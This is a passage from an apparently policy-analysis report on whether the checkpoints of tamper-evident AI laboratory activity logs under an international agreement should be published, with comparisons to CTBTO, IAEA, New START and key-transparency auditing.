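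| Checkpoint | Entries in the log | New entries |
|---|---|---|
| 21:00 | 600,115 | 115 |
| 22:00 | 600,228 | 113 |
| 23:00 | 601,140 | 912 |
| 00:00 | 602,061 | 921 |
| 01:00 | 602,175 | 114 |

Activity rose eightfold for two hours. A competitor might connect the surge with a new model, and an intelligence service might connect it with a military operation. Over several months, the figures would also show how fast the laboratory's business was growing.

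One remedy is padding, in which the operator adds fake entries so that the log appears to grow at a constant rate. *Key Transparency Architecture* (McMillion, 2026) describes this method for logs of the encryption keys that messaging apps use. If the laboratory filled every hour up to 1,000 entries, its log would reach 8.76 million entries in a year, 89% of them fake, and an inclusion proof would grow from 20 hashes to 24. But an hour with 1,400 real records would break the pattern, unless the laboratory held 400 back and risked missing its deadline. The laboratory could also claim that a record it did not want to show was padding. Every fake entry should therefore have a standard text that the laboratory can reveal on request.

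The simpler method described earlier, logging one batch of records an hour, sets no such upper limit, but State B can no longer prove how many records existed. To fix this, the laboratory could hash the number of records together with a secret random number, put the hash in the batch's entry, and reveal both numbers to inspectors later.

### The argument for publication

Supporters of publication can argue from three premises, which are not equally strong.

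Making checkpoints public would make a fork harder to sustain, because State B could request them anonymously among thousands of other readers and the laboratory would not know which history to send. But publication helps only if some readers save checkpoints and compare them, and the history of gossip on the web suggests that few will do so unless it is their job.

The strongest premise in the case for publication is that outsiders can check proof of a violation. A journalist or a university could verify two conflicting checkpoints with the laboratory's public key, without trusting State B or the agency. The parties would also have to publish the register of keys.

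Publishing checkpoints prevents the parties from jointly rewriting a history that outsiders have already saved, but it does not always stop them from hiding a fork. If the laboratory sent a second history to State B alone, the public would see only the first, and State B could stay silent to save the agreement. Requiring every recipient to publish what it received would help, but State B could break that rule too.

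### The argument for keeping checkpoints among the parties

Opponents can first argue that public checkpoints would reveal useful intelligence, but batching removes most of it, and the rival states with the best intelligence services would receive the checkpoints anyway. Gaps are harder to hide. If checkpoints stopped for three hours, a hacker would learn that an attack on the data centre had probably worked.

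A second objection is that false alarms would create public pressure, and politicians might feel obliged to treat some of them as cheating. In the earlier example, a one-hour deadline produced 7,300 late checkpoints a year from 1,000 data centres, and nearly all had innocent causes. The best reply is that secrecy may only delay the pressure, because alarms leak, and a leaked alarm may reach the press without the laboratory's explanation. The parties could publish yearly totals of late checkpoints, and release proof of a fork after three days, together with the laboratory's first explanation.

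The third objection is that some states would refuse to join, and that a weaker agreement that includes State A is worth more than a transparent one without it. Nobody can test this before negotiations begin. The parties could start by publishing only hashes, since a state that rejected even that would have to explain what harm the hashes could do.

### Test-ban data, shared among governments

Governments have settled a similar argument over data from nuclear test monitoring. Members of the CTBTO can see all its monitoring data, which authorised users get through secure accounts. The CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2022) requires states to protect information they receive in confidence but does not restrict exchanges of data for science.

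In February 2026, American officials accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. An official put its magnitude at about 2.75, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) reports two statements by the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd. On 6 February he said that the network had detected no event consistent with a test explosion. On 17 February, after further questions from journalists, CTBTO (2026) published the time and approximate coordinates of two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart. Floyd said they were far below the roughly 500 tonnes of TNT at which the network can identify a test.

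Outside experts could then examine the claim but not settle it. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian monitoring organisation, told NPR (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*) that the evidence was inconclusive, partly because only one station had recorded the signal. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no indicators of a test. China denied the accusation and called it "political manipulation", according to VCDNP (2026).

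Because every member received the data, governments with the right experts did not have to rely on the American account. The public got the coordinates more than five years after the event, in a second statement that was compatible with the first but could easily look like a change of story. Earlier publication would have avoided that impression but would not have settled the dispute, because a faint tremor, unlike two conflicting signatures, needs interpretation.

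### IAEA safeguards, confidential by default

Under its standard safeguards agreement, the IAEA may not publish what it learns or pass it to other states, although the agency may share specific information with its Board of Governors and with staff who need it. This confidentiality probably made it easier for governments to admit inspectors to plants full of commercial secrets.

According to Carnegie Endowment (2013), the Board normally reviews the annual safeguards report in June and authorises a public statement and summary, while the full report goes only to member states. In 2013 somebody leaked the full report for 2012. Carnegie's Mark Hibbs noticed that it focused more on whether states reported on time than any earlier edition had. Public checkpoints would expose late reporting, whereas in this case outsiders learned the details from a leak.

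The Board also releases some reports after discussing them. It lifted the restrictions on one report on Iran on 20 November 2025 (IAEA, 2025). Reports can leak much sooner. Iran News' *Leaked IAEA confidential report on Iran outrageous* quotes Russia's envoy in Vienna complaining that news agencies had published another report on Iran five minutes after Board members received it.

### New START, with private details and public totals

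Under New START, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons from 2011 until February 2026, the two sides exchanged detailed information privately and made very general figures public. They sent each other an average of five or six notifications a day, according to the Russian International Affairs Council. In CFR's *Nukes Without Limits*, Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator, described their deployments as "laid bare to the other side".

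Under Article VII of the *New START Treaty*, either side could publish data about its own forces and three totals for each side: deployed missiles and bombers, the warheads counted on them, and all launchers and bombers, deployed or not. It needed the other's agreement to publish anything else it had learned through the treaty. The first totals, for 5 February 2011, appeared on 1 June in the US State Department's *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2011).

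Outsiders could do little with these numbers beyond simple subtraction. The Federation of American Scientists' *New START Aggregate Numbers Released* subtracted Russia's 521 deployed missiles and bombers from its total of 865 and found that 344 were not deployed. Kristensen, in *New START Data Exchange*, had warned that the public might learn less than under the earlier START treaty, under which the United States released a much more detailed declaration on request.

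The private exchanges gave each government a detailed view of the other's forces, but a wider dispute still disrupted the treaty. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* recounts that Russia stopped the exchanges in 2023 over American support for Ukraine, and the United States followed. American reports still found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, though one said Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit in 2024. The public could not check either finding against the private data.

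Unlike a published total, a published checkpoint would commit the laboratory to detailed records that somebody could check later, but it would not reveal how much AI research takes place in State A. The parties could publish both.

Agreements on AI activity logs should not copy New START's consent rule without an exception for conflicting checkpoints. If State B needed State A's consent to publish two conflicting checkpoints from State A's log, State A could block the release of evidence against itself.

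### Publishing hashes, or publishing late

The laboratory could sign a list of the day's 24 checkpoint hashes every midnight, and the agency could publish it. Each hash should cover the checkpoint's text but not its signature, because some algorithms produce a different signature each time they sign the same text. With post-quantum signatures, the lists from 500 laboratories would total about 1.6 megabytes a day. The lists would conceal the size of each log. They would also conceal any outage that ended before midnight, provided the laboratory had caught up on its missed checkpoints by then.

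If State B had received a false ten o'clock checkpoint, the checkpoint's hash would not match the public list of hashes, and State B would discover the fork without contacting another government. State B should read the list from several archives in case the laboratory and a dishonest agency had prepared a false copy. An outsider with only the hashes could not tell whether one checkpoint extended the last, and so could miss a rewritten history. The outsider would find a fork only if two signed lists for the same day came to light, or if somebody supplied a checkpoint that did not match the list.

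Delayed release would fill part of this gap. After 90 days, when the information about activity would be old, the agency would publish the full checkpoints and their consistency proofs. Anyone could then confirm that the checkpoints matched the earlier hashes and that the log had only been added to.

The first START treaty is a detailed precedent for delayed publication. The US State Department's *Releasability of Information Contained in Notifications* (2002) lists 153 kinds of notification. Either side could publish 100 of them three months after the activity ended. For another 29, the side that supplied the information could extend the delay indefinitely. The remaining 24 stayed secret, including notifications of accidental weapon losses and requests for meetings of the compliance commission. An AI agreement should make release automatic, because State A could otherwise extend the delay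 to keep a fork secret.

### Secret witnesses and outside auditors

The parties could instead give every checkpoint to neutral witnesses who promised to keep it secret. Each month the witnesses would announce whether they had found a conflict. This would reveal almost nothing about the laboratory, but the public would have to trust the witnesses. Letting the witnesses publish any two conflicting checkpoints would remove much of this weakness, since outsiders could verify that evidence themselves.

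Messaging services use outside auditors in a similar way. A service that distributes its users' encryption keys could insert a false key and read someone's messages, so it records all the keys in a log. In the design McMillion describes, an auditor downloads each change to the log, checks that the operator has built the log's tree correctly and signs the checkpoint. The service sends users this signature with its answers. Audits run in the background, and users reject signatures older than an agreed limit.

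The auditor learns how many changes the log contains, their order and roughly when each happened, but it does not see names or keys and cannot tell real changes from padding. An auditor of an AI log could likewise check hashed batches without reading the records. According to *keytrans* (2025), the minutes of an IETF meeting, the internet company Cloudflare has written an auditor program to complement one by the messaging service Signal.

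An auditor that colludes with the operator can sign two histories. McMillion therefore suggests using several auditors and requiring signatures from at least a majority, and lets cautious users compare checkpoints themselves. The public could make that comparison for an AI log only if it received the checkpoints or their hashes:

| What the public receives | What it learns about activity | Can an outsider detect a fork? |
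|---|---|---|
| Full checkpoints and consistency proofs every hour | Outages, and the log's growth unless the laboratory hides it | Yes, with a checkpoint from each history |
| A signed list of hashes every day | Outages that last past midnight | Only with two conflicting lists, or a checkpoint that does not match |
| Full checkpoints and proofs after 90 days | Old outages and growth | Yes, but up to 90 days late |
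| Monthly statements from secret witnesses | Almost nothing | No, unless the witnesses may publish the evidence |
| An auditor's signature on each hourly hash | Outages | Only with two signed hashes for the same hour, or a checkpoint that does not match |
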